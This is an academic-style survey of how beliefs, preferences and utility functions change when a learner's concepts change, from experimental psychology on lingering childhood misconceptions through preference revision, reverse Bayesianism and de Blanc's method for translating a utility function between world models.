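The childhood concept of life seems to persist even in biologists, the people most likely to have overwritten it. In *Developmental “Roots” in Mature Biological Knowledge*, Goldberg and Thompson-Schill (2009) showed undergraduates the names of animals, plants and nonliving things, and asked whether each was alive. The students were slower and less accurate with plants than with animals. They also had more trouble with nonliving things that move or occur naturally, such as rivers, than with objects such as brooms. Goldberg and Thompson-Schill then tested biology professors at Yale and Johns Hopkins, who had taught the subject for 25 years on average, according to Scientific American's *Don't Know Much Biology*. The professors still showed a gap between plants and animals, though a smaller one, and they did no better than the students with nonliving things.

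Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, looked in physical scientists for a different childhood habit, explaining natural things by their purpose. Physical scientists explicitly reject such explanations, but under time pressure they were inclined to accept statements such as "the earth has an ozone layer to protect it from UV light". People in a hurry might be readier to agree with any statement, but that would not explain the delays in the other experiments, because Shtulman and Harrington's participants were slower on conflicting statements whether the right answer was "true" or "false".

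Shtulman and Harrington's older group included ten science professors, whose delay was 0.46 seconds, compared with 0.82 for humanities professors and 0.72 for people who were not professors. Shtulman and Harrington treat the three groups as comparable because the differences were not statistically significant, but with only ten scientists, the study could easily have missed a real reduction. The professors did clearly differ in accuracy, doing 9 percentage points worse on conflicting statements than on the others, compared with 20 points worse for the non-professors.

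Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, point out a weakness in all these studies of experts. A biologist who works on reactions inside cells may not think about whether plants are alive any more often than anyone else does, and a string theorist has no special reason to think about ozone.

Brain-imaging studies of physics match the expert to the task more closely. In 2007, Kevin Dunbar and colleagues scanned college-educated adults while they watched two balls of different sizes fall. In those who correctly judged it natural for the balls to fall at the same rate, watching this happen increased activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, which helps detect errors and conflicts. In 2014, Steve Masson, Patrice Potvin and colleagues in Montreal found more activity in the same region in physics experts than in novices when they judged electric circuits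 that look right but could not work. LEARN Quebec describes these results, and similar ones from mechanics, as evidence that experts inhibit a misconception they still have. *What happens to naive ideas in an experts' mind?* describes the Montreal group's later scans of 25 physicists with doctorates. According to Shtulman and Young, scientists in this line of research were faster and more accurate than non-scientists but still slower on counterintuitive ideas.

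The scans are weaker evidence than they seem. Each analysis compares thousands of small brain regions, so some will differ by chance. In most of these studies, including those from 2007 and 2014, no difference in the inhibition regions survived a strict correction for this. The anterior cingulate is also active in many kinds of difficult task, so extra activity there could mean that experts are suppressing an old idea or just that they find the question hard.

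### Seven minutes of teaching

Shtulman and Young tried to remove the delay. They had 138 undergraduates judge 240 statements about life and matter, take a seven-minute tutorial on one of the two topics, and then judge 240 more. The tutorial on life explained what all living things have in common and refuted the idea that life means moving by oneself, using algae and comets as examples. The students' accuracy on counterintuitive statements rose from 81% to 92% for the topic they had studied. Their delay shrank from 138 to 101 milliseconds on average, but it shrank just as much on the topic they had not studied, so practice with the task explains the change.

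In a separate experiment with 100 students, showing scientific diagrams between the statements also improved accuracy without improving speed. Shtulman and Young reason that if teaching led people straight to the scientific answer, it would also make their answers faster. They conclude that both interpretations come to mind and that teaching helps people choose the right one. But decades of training seem to speed scientists up, and seven minutes is a weak test of whether the delay can disappear.

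Other researchers have found the same pattern in many tasks. Dumontheil, Brookman Byrne and colleagues list several, including comparing shapes that differ in area but not in perimeter. According to *An understanding of falling bodies across schooling and experience* (2023), the hypothesis that learning neither erases nor transforms misconceptions has been "repeatedly confirmed". The delay is well established, but it is less certain that a surviving misconception causes it.

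### Suppression, competition or difficulty

Three explanations would fit the basic result. On the *suppression* account, reading "coral is alive" brings the childhood answer to mind, and the person has to inhibit it before giving the scientific one. On the *competition* account, both answers come to mind and the person gives the stronger one without having to inhibit the other, so the delay should be longest when the two are almost equally strong. The *difficulty* account explains the delay without an old concept, by proposing that people retrieve some facts more slowly because the facts are unfamiliar or the examples unusual. For instance, people take longer to confirm that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is, and nobody attributes that delay to a conflicting childhood theory.

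Some of the statements in these experiments are also hard for reasons unrelated to childhood concepts. Shtulman and Valcarcel count "fire is composed of matter" as false, but a flame consists largely of hot gas, so a student may have good reason to hesitate.

Shtulman and Legare tested one version of the difficulty account, in which people respond slowly because they seldom see the words together. They measured how often each pair, such as "oaks" and "alive", appears in the same published document. They also had students rate how well each thing fits the intuitive theory, which for life meant whether it moves by itself, has goals and senses its surroundings. The ratings explained 35% of the variation in accuracy and 26% of the variation in speed, while the pair frequencies explained 10% and 5%.

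This is good evidence against a purely verbal explanation, though the ratings had an advantage in the comparison because they came from the same students who judged the statements. It does not rule out the penguin explanation, that people are simply slower with unusual examples. Something that moves, has goals and senses its surroundings is a typical living thing, so the same ratings would predict the delay under that explanation too.

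People may also hesitate because they are unsure which meaning the experimenter intends, since "weight" can mean either heaviness in the hand or the pull of gravity on a mass. Shtulman and Legare reply that trained people and scientists still show the delay. They also used predicates such as "has DNA", which have no everyday second meaning.

The most direct evidence that an old concept survives comes from people who had unlimited time to answer. Deborah Zaitchik and Gregg Solomon asked patients with Alzheimer's disease what it means for something to be alive. The patients were more likely to mention movement than eating, breathing or growing, whereas healthy people of the same age usually mentioned only the biological properties. The patients also tended to judge that the sun is alive and that flowers are not. Because the first question was open, the patients could have given any definition,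 and they gave a child's. A true-or-false question about coral has only one wrong answer, which is also the childish one, so we can't tell from a mistake whether the old concept caused it.

Even so, the patients may have worked out that definition afresh instead of remembering it, since anyone who lost the biology would still see that animals move and plants don't. Shtulman and Harrington suggest that perception and everyday speech keep supporting the old theories, since the sun appears to cross the sky and people talk of sunsets and warm coats. An idea that still works in daily life would also keep what Ohlsson calls its cognitive utility.

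Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the accounts:

- *Conflict or difficulty*: researchers could match the conflicting statements with others that are just as unfamiliar and involve equally unusual examples, but about which children have no theory. If the delay is the same, the old concept isn't needed to explain it.
- *Stored or rebuilt*: they could follow children into adulthood and compare those who once held a misconception with those who never did. A stored concept should slow down only the first group.
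- *Suppression or competition*: they could ask a question whose right answer is the intuitive one immediately after a question on which intuition is wrong. If people had just inhibited the intuition, they should be unusually slow to use it. Competition alone does not predict this.

### What contraction leaves out

In the AGM model, a belief given up through contraction doesn't persist in this way, because the learner's later conclusions depend only on the beliefs that remain. The closest equivalent is the recovery postulate, under which the heat learner regains its fluid theory if it accepts *k* again. But that requires new information, whereas a biology professor's old concepts can resurface under time pressure alone.

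The coexistence findings show that a learner's commitments are an incomplete guide to what it will do, but they do not refute AGM. If a belief set records commitments, as Levi holds, a physicist who hastily accepts a purpose-based explanation has failed to live up to a commitment. A fuller model of what the learner will do would need at least two bodies of belief and a rule for which one the learner uses in which conditions. The principle of minimal change cannot supply that rule, because it concerns which beliefs to keep, and here the learner has kept both bodies.

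### A goal that stays with the old concept

If an old concept remains usable, a goal may remain attached to it. A person could then state the goal in terms of the new concept and sincerely endorse it, yet apply it using the old concept when there is no time to think. This is a hypothesis about values that goes beyond the evidence on beliefs.

Suppose the captain of a small boat has resolved to harm no living thing and knows that coral is alive. When there is time to study the chart, the captain anchors on sand. In a squall, the captain avoids the turtles but drops anchor on the coral.

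The captain's choice fits the hypothesis, but it has at least two other possible explanations. The captain may have momentarily failed to think of coral as alive, in which case the goal now uses the new concept and the captain only made a factual mistake. Or the captain may care more about turtles than about coral at any speed, an ordinary preference that the stated goal leaves out.

An experiment could tell these apart by asking the same people to classify things as living or not and to choose which of them to protect, once under time pressure and once with time to think. The hypothesis predicts that some people under time pressure will classify coral correctly but still sacrifice it, even though they protect it as carefully as turtles when they have time to think. If people sacrifice coral only when they also misclassify it, the findings about beliefs are enough to explain their behaviour.

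None of the experiments described here tested this. Their participants judged words, statements and explanations, and had no goal that depended on the concept. Shtulman and Harrington say their results do not show how intuitive theories affect reasoning outside the laboratory. They suggest that the old theories may help explain why people who know more science are often no more likely to accept human evolution or human-caused climate change. But accepting a theory is still a matter of belief rather than goals.

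If the hypothesis is true, the old concept that lets a learner check its revised goal may also guide its actions without its noticing. Comparing particular cases, as suggested for SL, the physics tutor, would not reveal this if the learner had plenty of time to answer, so the learner would have to decide some of the cases quickly.

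## How should preferences change when beliefs or awareness change?

Many preferences depend on both what a person believes and what the person wants, as the captain's choice of anchorage does. A *derived* preference is one that a person holds because of other preferences together with some beliefs. A *basic* preference does not rest on others like this. (Philosophers also use the terms "extrinsic" and "intrinsic".)

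Suppose a shopper gives healthy teeth a utility of 10 and decayed teeth 0, and adds 1 for the taste of a herbal toothpaste. The shopper believes that a standard toothpaste gives a 90% chance of healthy teeth and the herbal one a 60% chance:

EU(standard) = 0.9 × 10 = 9

EU(herbal) = 0.6 × 10 + 1 = 7

The shopper then reads that the herbal toothpaste also contains fluoride and raises its chance of keeping teeth healthy to 90%. Its expected utility rises to 10, so the shopper now prefers it. The utilities of healthy teeth, decayed teeth and the taste have not changed.

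Basic preferences can change too. Someone who gets food poisoning from an oyster may stop enjoying all oysters, including ones they know to be safe. But economists have tried to explain many apparent changes of taste without any change in basic preferences. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences and changing information can explain addiction, habits and fashion, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences. According to the entry, it is doubtful that this works in every case. Nor can a learner always keep its basic preferences and recalculate after a discovery, as the shopper did. Recalculating requires each outcome to already have a utility, and in an ontological crisis some outcomes do not have one.

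### Revising a ranking

Some researchers have applied the methods of belief revision directly to preferences. In 1995, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson described four operations. In *revision* a person comes to prefer one thing to another, and in *contraction* the person gives up such a preference. *Addition* enlarges the set of alternatives, and *subtraction* reduces it.

A single new preference often leaves the rest of the new ranking open. In an example adapted from the encyclopedia, a person who ranks three brands of mustard A, B, C comes to like C better than A. Three strict rankings fit this new preference: C, A, B and B, C, A, which each reverse two of the three old comparisons, and C, B, A, which reverses all three. Minimal change therefore rules out C, B, A but leaves the other two tied. Hansson solves this by letting the input include more information, such as which brand should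 move. If the person has grown fond of C, only C should move, which gives C, A, B. If the person has grown tired of A, only A should move, which gives B, C, A.

Giving up a preference raises the same problem. Mindolin and Chomicki (2009), in *Contracting preference relations for database applications*, consider someone who ranks four items and no longer prefers the first to the fourth. The person must also give up some of the comparisons that imply this preference, and there are four ways to do so without giving up more than necessary. Three of them remove two other comparisons, and one removes three. Mindolin and Chomicki suggest that software should propose one solution and let the user correct it or name preferences to protect. Alechina, Liu and Logan (2015), in *Efficient minimal preference change*, give a fast algorithm for finding a minimal way to give up a single preference, so speed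 need not be the obstacle. The difficulty is knowing which of several equally small changes the person would want.

### Ranking the comparisons themselves

Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, answer this with a second ranking, which orders the comparisons by importance. The learner starts with a strict ranking π of some items. Its *direct comparisons* are those between neighbours in the ranking, and the rest follow by transitivity. New preference information *o* arrives, and the learner must accept it. The learner builds the revised preference, π ▷ *o*, in three steps:

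1. Start with *o* and add every old comparison that does not form a cycle with it.
2. Take the remaining direct comparisons in order of importance and add each one if it doesn't create a cycle.
3. If several comparisons are equally important, add all of them or none.

Suppose a diner prefers fish to chicken and chicken to lentils, and therefore fish to lentils. A trusted doctor tells the diner to prefer lentils to fish. If the diner simply adds this, the result is a cycle: fish over chicken, chicken over lentils, lentils over fish. Deleting "fish over lentils" doesn't help, because the other two old comparisons still imply it. (Chomicki, in *Database Querying under Changing Preferences*, analyses conflicts of this sort, which return even when the new preference has priority.) The diner has to give up at least one of the two direct comparisons:

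| More important comparison | Revised preference |
|---|---|
| Fish over chicken | Lentils, then fish, then chicken |
| Chicken over lentils | Chicken, then lentils, then fish |
| Neither | Lentils over fish, with chicken unranked |

In the first case the diner ends up preferring lentils to chicken, the opposite of an earlier preference, although the doctor never mentioned chicken.

Haret and Wallner show that four postulates characterise this procedure. In the formulas, a raised plus sign means adding whatever follows by transitivity:

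- *P1*: π ▷ *o* contains *o*, some direct comparisons from π and whatever follows from these, and it has no cycles.
- *P2*: π ▷ *o* keeps every comparison that is not part of a conflict with *o*.
- *P3*: π ▷ (*o*₁ ∪ *o*₂)⁺ ⊆ ((π ▷ *o*₁) ∪ *o*₂)⁺.
- *P4*: if ((π ▷ *o*₁) ∪ *o*₂)⁺ has no cycles, then it is included in π ▷ (*o*₁ ∪ *o*₂)⁺.

P1 serves the same purpose as several AGM postulates, including success and closure, and P2 corresponds to vacuity. P3 and P4 concern new information that has two parts. If no cycle results, revising by both parts together must give the same result as revising by the first and then adding the second.

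P3 and P4 need a restriction that has no counterpart in AGM. Suppose the old ranking, from best to worst, is 1, 2, 3, 4, and the learner accepts that 4 is better than 1. If "3 over 4" is its least important comparison, it drops that one and keeps "1 over 2" and "2 over 3". If it must also accept that 3 is better than 1, it can no longer keep both of those. Once it drops one of them, "3 over 4" can return, even though it is the least important. Haret and Wallner therefore apply P3 and P4 only where the second piece of information does not rule out a combination of old comparisons that the first allowed.

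With that restriction, a procedure satisfies the postulates exactly when it behaves as if it followed some ranking of comparisons. Like an entrenchment ordering, the ranking makes the learner's choices coherent but does not establish that they are right. Haret and Wallner acknowledge this and offer two simple rankings only as proof of concept. One treats all comparisons as equally important, and the other protects those nearest the top.

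### Facts do not arrive as preferences

This procedure starts from new preference information that the learner accepts as authoritative. The authority can be another person or the learner's own moral commitments. Haret and Wallner deliberately leave aside where the information comes from, but an ontological change does not supply it. The adopted child who learns to distinguish biological from social family gains two concepts and some facts, but these do not determine whether a holiday with the adoptive parents ranks above one with the birth parents. Someone has to supply that comparison before the procedure can start. The procedure also assumes a fixed set of items, but the child now has alternatives that the old ranking did not include.

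A long tradition going back to David Hume holds that the facts cannot supply the missing comparison. On this view, learning a fact can show that a derived preference rests on a false belief, but reason cannot condemn a basic preference unless it conflicts with the person's other preferences. Some philosophers disagree, arguing for example that preferences are a kind of belief. The adopted child has a problem even if Hume was right, because the child's goal has become ambiguous rather than mistaken.

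### Preferences that change because beliefs do

*From Belief Change to Preference Change* (Lang and van der Torre, 2008) starts from facts instead. In its main example, someone wants to eat sushi, learns that the fish is old, and no longer wants it. In the model, this person ranks possible worlds separately by plausibility and by desirability. Eating fresh sushi is most desirable, followed by not eating, then eating old sushi.

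On one of the interpretations they consider, a person compares two options by looking at the most plausible worlds in which each is true. At first the person assumes that the fish is fresh, so they compare eating fresh sushi with not eating, and prefer to eat. After learning that the fish is old, they compare eating old sushi with not eating, and prefer not to eat. The news changed how plausible the worlds are relative to each other, but not how desirable they are.

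Lang and van der Torre then ask which plausible properties such changes have. One is that someone who wants something should still want it after learning that it is true. On the interpretation above, this holds if revision meets the two conditions that Darwiche and Pearl proposed for preserving the order of worlds.

Learning something one already believes can still change one's preferences. In an illustration of the formal counterexample, a commuter normally takes the bus and arrives on time. Driving would be more pleasant, but the commuter expects to be late by car and so prefers the bus. A colleague then says, "You'll be on time," which the commuter already believed. If the commuter responds by treating every world with a punctual arrival as more plausible than every world without one, the most plausible way of driving now includes arriving on time, and the commuter prefers to drive. The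 commuter has applied to the car a prediction that made sense only for the bus. Under modest conditions on revision, preferences stay the same if the person already expected the news to be true whichever option they took.

The model keeps basic preferences fixed by assuming that the person has already ranked every possible world. Lang and van der Torre point out that this depends on the language. If the language describes whether the person eats but not whether the fish is fresh, the preference between worlds does change. Now suppose the person acquires the concept of freshness for the first time. "Eating" divides into eating fresh fish and eating old fish, and the earlier preference for eating over not eating does not determine where eating old fish ranks. The person can work this out if they already dread being sick, but not if their basic preference was simply for eating sushi.

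### Discovering new possibilities

*Awareness growth* means coming to consider possibilities that one had not previously conceived of. The best-known rule for it comes from the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø. Their paper *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010) defines a state as a complete list of what each available act would lead to. With two acts and two possible consequences, there are 2² = 4 states. If the learner discovers a third consequence, there are 3² = 9 states, five of them new. If it discovers a third act instead, there are 2³ = 8 states, because each old state divides in two.

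A learner can also discover that an act may have a consequence it had thought impossible. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors' preference for the bowls was derived from wanting the patients to recover, so anyone who learned that the bowls helped spread yellow fever could reverse that preference and still want the patients to recover.

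In ordinary Bayesian learning, evidence rules out some possibilities, and those that remain keep their relative likelihoods. Karni and Vierø apply the same idea when possibilities are added. For any two states *s* and *t* that the learner already considered possible,

P_new(*s*) / P_new(*t*) = P_old(*s*) / P_old(*t*)

When a new act divides the old states, the rule applies to the groups of new states that replace them.

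For example, a doctor thinks a treatment has a 60% chance of curing a patient, a 30% chance of partly helping and a 10% chance of doing nothing. The doctor then learns of a side effect that nobody had imagined, and gives it a 20% chance of happening instead of those three outcomes. The original outcomes now share the remaining 80%, so their chances fall to 48%, 24% and 8%, which keeps them in the same 6:3:1 ratio.

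The rule does not supply the 20%. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesianism is no better off, because it does not supply the probabilities a learner starts with. This is a fair reply to the charge that their theory is unusually incomplete, but the doctor still needs the number to make a decision. The doctor also needs a utility for the side effect. If a cure is worth 10, partial help 4 and no effect 0, the treatment's expected utility before the discovery is 7.2. If the side effect is worth −5, the expected utility becomes

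0.8 × 7.2 + 0.2 × (−5) = 4.76

An alternative treatment that is certain to give 5 would now be better. But if the side effect had only a 10% chance, the original treatment would be worth 5.98 and would still be the right choice.

Familiar outcomes keep their old utilities in this calculation because Karni and Vierø assume they do. Their axiom of *invariant risk preferences* requires a learner who prefers one gamble over familiar outcomes to another to keep that preference after the discovery. The new utility function therefore extends the old one, up to the choice of scale. The axiom is reasonable when the doctor merely learns of a side effect, but less so when the doctor learns that some "cured" patients are free of infection while others have only lost their symptoms. A gamble on being cured is then no longer a gamble on a single familiar outcome, and the axiom does not specify which kind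 of cure should keep the utility of 10.

### Counterexamples to keeping the ratios

Philosophers have challenged the part of the theory that concerns probabilities. In 2021, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson gave the example of someone whose partner claims to be working late but is seen entering the house of that person's best friend. The person concludes that the two are having an affair, not just good friends. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise birthday party, which the person had not considered. An affair now seems less likely relative to friendship, even though the person was already aware of both possibilities.

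Some invented numbers show why the ratio should change. Suppose the person originally thought friendship nine times as likely as an affair, but thought that a secret visit had a 50% chance of happening during an affair and only a 1% chance between friends. After the visit, an affair is more than five times as likely as friendship:

(0.1 × 0.5) : (0.9 × 0.01) = 0.05 : 0.009

If thinking of a party raises the chance that friends would visit secretly to 10%, the ratio of affair to friendship becomes 0.05 to 0.09, making friendship nearly twice as likely. The party is one of the things friends might be doing, so imagining it changes how well friendship explains the visit. An explanation separate from both friendship and an affair would have lowered both probabilities without changing their ratio.

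Ratios can also shift when a learner only draws a new distinction. In another of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, someone wondering whether a cinema is showing a thriller or a comedy realizes that the film's language may be easy or difficult. They expect the cinema's owner to choose a film in easy language, which they associate with thrillers, so a thriller becomes more likely relative to a comedy.

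Anna Mahtani argued in the same year that the rule can give conflicting advice. Suppose you are about to see a fair ten-pence coin tossed, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You give heads, tails and lion a probability of 0.5 each. Then you learn that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side instead, and you give Stonehenge a probability of 0.1. If you keep the ratio of heads to tails, heads stays at 0.5 and lion falls to 0.4, which is right for a fair coin. If you keep the ratio of heads to lion, both fall to 0.45, and you now believe that a fair coin favours tails. You can keep both ratios only if you give Stonehenge a probability of zero. In Karni and Vierø's terms, which ratio you should keep depends on whether Stonehenge is a new consequence or a finer description of an old one.

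Joe Roussos replies that these objections treat separate steps as one. Before applying the rule, a learner must work out which propositions in its new language correspond to those in the old one. That step resolves the coin example. After applying the rule, the learner can revise its beliefs in the ordinary way. This resolves the example of the suspected affair, because the person first adds the party as a possibility and then reconsiders what the visit is evidence for.

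This reply keeps the rule but limits what it can determine. In the coin example, the rule doesn't tell you which ratio to keep unless you also know that the coin is fair. In the other example, the learner ends up changing the ratio it was supposed to preserve. Steele and Stefánsson go further, concluding that awareness growth blurs the boundary between a learner's old and new commitments, so there is no general notion of conservative change. If they are right, a learner that acquires new concepts cannot rely on minimal change even for its probabilities.

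### When the old categories were mistaken

In all these examples, the old possibilities still make sense after the discovery. If the categories they rely on were mistaken, it may be unclear what the ratios compare.

In the simplest case, an old possibility turns out to be impossible. A chemist might once have thought it twice as likely that a burning metal loses a lot of phlogiston as that it loses a little. Once the chemist accepts that there is no phlogiston, both possibilities have probability zero, so there is no ratio to keep. Karni, with Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), later extended the theory so that a discovery can rule out states the learner had thought possible, but this extension does not help the chemist decide how likely the new possibilities are.

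Splitting a confused concept creates a different problem. For example, a child's idea of weight may still combine being heavy with being heavy for one's size. A large log and a pebble are thrown into a pond, and the child knows that one will sink and the other will float, but thinks the "heavier" one is three times as likely to be the one that sinks. After learning to distinguish weight from density, the child could apply the 3 : 1 ratio to the object that weighs more, and expect the log to sink. Or the child could apply it to the denser object, and expect the pebble to sink with only 75% confidence, although the new theory makes this almost certain. The old ratio reflected the child's experience with a confused concept, so the child should not apply it unchanged to either weight or density.

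Karni and Vierø's model avoids this difficulty because each new state either belongs to exactly one old state or was not among the old states. This gives a simple *translation map*, a function that assigns new states to old ones. The child starts without such a function, because "the log sinks" corresponds to "the heavier one sinks" if "heavier" meant weight and to "the lighter one sinks" if it meant density.

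The axiom about utilities depends on the same correspondence. If the child had wanted to carry the "lighter" of the two objects home, keeping the old utilities would not settle which one to pick up, because the child would first have to decide whether the goal was about weight or density. A child who wanted to spare their arms would have a reason to choose weight, but that reason is found in neither the old probabilities nor the new physics.

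## Can a utility function be translated from the old model to the new one?

The child with the log and the pebble has no map from new states to old ones. De Blanc proposed a way to compute such a map, φ, from the two world models alone, without asking what the goal was for. Finding φ is the hard part, because with φ the learner can score a new state *s* by looking up the utility of its old counterpart, *U*(φ(*s*)).

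### A map in each direction

De Blanc works with *finite-state models*, which have a finite number of states hidden from the learner. At each time step, the learner takes an action, the model moves to its next state, and the learner receives a signal. For each action *x*, a transition matrix *T*ˣ gives the probability of each next state given the current one. The probability of each signal depends only on the state the model has just entered, and is given by an output matrix *A*. The old and new models must use the same actions and signals, which de Blanc treats as fixed features of the learner's body.

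The map φ is *stochastic*, meaning that it gives each new state a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is therefore a weighted average of old utilities:

*U*_new(*s*) = Σ φ(*r* | *s*) · *U*_old(*r*)

De Blanc wants φ to meet three conditions:

- It depends only on the structure of the two models, so relabelling the states makes no difference.
- If the models have exactly the same structure, φ matches each state with its twin.
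- If they have nearly the same structure, φ nearly does so.

To make "nearly" precise, he adds a reverse map from old states to new ones. He writes it φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse, and he looks for the pair of maps that best lets each model simulate the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, for example, one translates the new state into the old model with φ, applies the old transition matrix, and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the translated states should produce the right signals:

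φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ ≈ *T*₁ˣ and φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹ ≈ *T*₀ˣ

*A*₀φ ≈ *A*₁ and *A*₁φ⁻¹ ≈ *A*₀

Here 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. De Blanc measures closeness by *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, *D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*i*) log(*P*(*i*)/*Q*(*i*)). It is zero when the approximation *Q* equals the true distribution *P*, and it grows when *Q* gives a low probability to something that *P* makes likely. The best pair of maps minimises the total, summed over actions and over the columns of each matrix:

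Σₓ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + Σₓ *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹)

No utility appears anywhere in this total, so a learner would use the same map whatever its goal was.

### A corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc's test case is a learner that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

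De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them step by step until no small change helped. Because this method can get stuck on a solution that is only locally best, he ran it ten times and kept the best result:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
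| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a learner in new cell 4 moves right. φ maps new cell 4 to old cell 3, a step right leads to old cell 4, and φ⁻¹ maps that to new cell 5, which is correct. If the learner moves left instead, the step leads from old cell 3 to old cell 2, which φ⁻¹ maps to new cell 2 with probability 0.715 and new cell 3 with probability 0.270. The correct answer is new cell 3, so this prediction adds log₂(1/0.270), or about 1.9 bits, to the total. If φ⁻¹ had mapped old cell 2 entirely to new cell 2, the penalty would have been infinite.

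The translation preserves the goal. The old utilities were 0, 0, 0, 1, and the new ones are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, so the learner still heads for the right-hand end of the corridor. Most people would agree that it should, though de Blanc mentions a less plausible reading on which the learner should stop one step short because the corridor is longer than it expected.

### The goal "third cell"

Suppose instead that the goal was to stand in the third cell, with utilities 0, 0, 1, 0. De Blanc does not try this goal, but applying his published map to it gives new utilities of 0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0, so the learner walks to the fourth cell.

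In the old corridor, "two steps from the left end" and "one step from the right end" described the same cell. In the new corridor they describe different cells, and φ gives more weight to the one next to the right end. This translation is right if the designer wanted the learner beside a door near that end, but wrong if the designer wanted it under a lamp two steps from the left end. Neither model contains a door or a lamp, and under de Blanc's conditions the learner must ignore labels such as "third".

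The value of 0.496 for the middle cell is also odd. It comes from the cell's resemblance to two old cells, since it is two steps from the left end, like old cell 3, and two steps from the right end, like old cell 2. It does not measure uncertainty about location, because a learner in the middle cell knows where it is. Expected utility nevertheless treats the resemblance as a probability, so this learner would prefer certainty of reaching the middle cell to a 45% chance of reaching cell 4 and a 55% chance of ending up in cell 1. Yet the middle cell has full value for someone who wanted the lamp and none for someone who wanted the door.

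No other goal could make this learner prefer the middle cell to both its neighbours either. New cells 2 and 4 have the utilities of old cells 2 and 3, respectively, and the middle cell's utility is roughly the average of the two.

De Blanc observes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers the original. This is true of the end cells, but the new middle cell comes back as itself with probability only 0.276, which is lower than its probability of coming back as either neighbour. A designer could use this round trip to find states for which the old model has no good match. It would help less with the lamp, because new cell 4, where the learner wrongly goes, comes back as itself with probability 0.715.

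### Well formed but unwanted

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to finite-state models and takes too much computation for large ones. He leaves open what to do when the learner's sensors or motors change, when the models use time steps of different lengths, and when the states are continuous. Moving from atoms to quantum fields would raise at least the problem of continuous states. He also imagines that, before switching the agent on, designers would write a utility function for one model they understand and have a program translate it to every other model the agent might adopt. They could then inspect the translations in advance, but only for models they had thought to include.

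Colthurst (2013) raises the more basic objection that a translated function may be well formed and still not be what the agent wants. In one example, a robot on a line with positions 0 to 9 has a utility equal to its position. It then learns to distinguish a hundred positions, 0 to 99, ten for each old one. If φ maps each new position to the old one that contains it, positions 80 to 89 all have a utility of 8, and a robot at 80 has no reason to move forward unless it can reach 90. Colthurst thinks the robot should want something smoother, such as a utility of *x*/10.

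The suggested remedy is to put a prior over utility functions. The robot would choose the function with the highest prior among those that preserve the old utilities on average, so the ten new positions inside old position 8 would have an average utility of 8. (Strictly, this gives (*x* − 4.5)/10, which ranks the positions in the same way as *x*/10.) The prior would express *meta-preferences*, or preferences about what one's preferences should be. Colthurst gives smoothness, symmetry and simplicity as examples, and stresses that mathematics cannot supply such preferences. If a robot is cautious about gambling with one resource and then discovers another, its old utility function does not determine how cautious it should be with the new resource.

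A reader replied that φ is stochastic, so its probabilities can shift gradually and smooth out the steps. This deals with the staircase but not with the general objection. Of two robots with identical world models, one might want to get as far along a line as possible and the other to get across a bridge. Smoothness suits the first but not the second, since being halfway across a bridge is no use.

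Colthurst also objects that the learner seldom needs to construct φ, because the evidence for a new model usually suggests how it corresponds to the old one. This objection is described as the smaller one, but it may be more useful in practice. Special relativity, for example, came with a rule for combining velocities as well as limiting them to the speed of light. In the corridor, the learner presumably found the extra cell in a particular place. If it was hidden behind a curtain just before the right end, the third cell is still third and the lamp is still above it. De Blanc's method discards this information about the discovery when it compares the finished models.

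### Concepts that any rival model must contain

De Blanc's search returns a map even when no good one exists. Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025) instead examines when a learner can be sure that one of its concepts will have a counterpart in another model, even one it has never seen.

They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to what they might observe in two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂. They may explain those observations with different *latent variables*, quantities that nobody observes directly but that account for what people observe. Alice's latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

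- *Mediation*: Λ accounts for everything the two parts have to do with each other. For someone who knows Λ, learning about one part gives no further information about the other, so *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) · *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

Temperature is their standard example. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of gas in a box at equilibrium. Temperature is redundant because measuring either chunk gives a very precise estimate of it. It also mediates, because once the temperature is known, the motion of the molecules in one chunk reveals almost nothing more about the other. John Wentworth (2025) explains why in *The Plan*. Each collision magnifies any uncertainty about the molecules' velocities, so soon only the total energy, the number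 of molecules and the volume of the box are useful for making predictions. This limit comes from the gas itself, so it applies to a superintelligence as much as to a person.

The theorem states that if Alice's latent is natural, and Bob's latent mediates between the same two parts, then Alice's latent is a function of Bob's. The exact case has a short proof:

1. Alice's latent is redundant, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are always equal. Bob predicts the same observations, so they are always equal in his model too.
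2. Fix a value of Bob's latent. Given that value, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, and so are *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂).
3. Two quantities that are always equal can be independent only if they have a single possible value.
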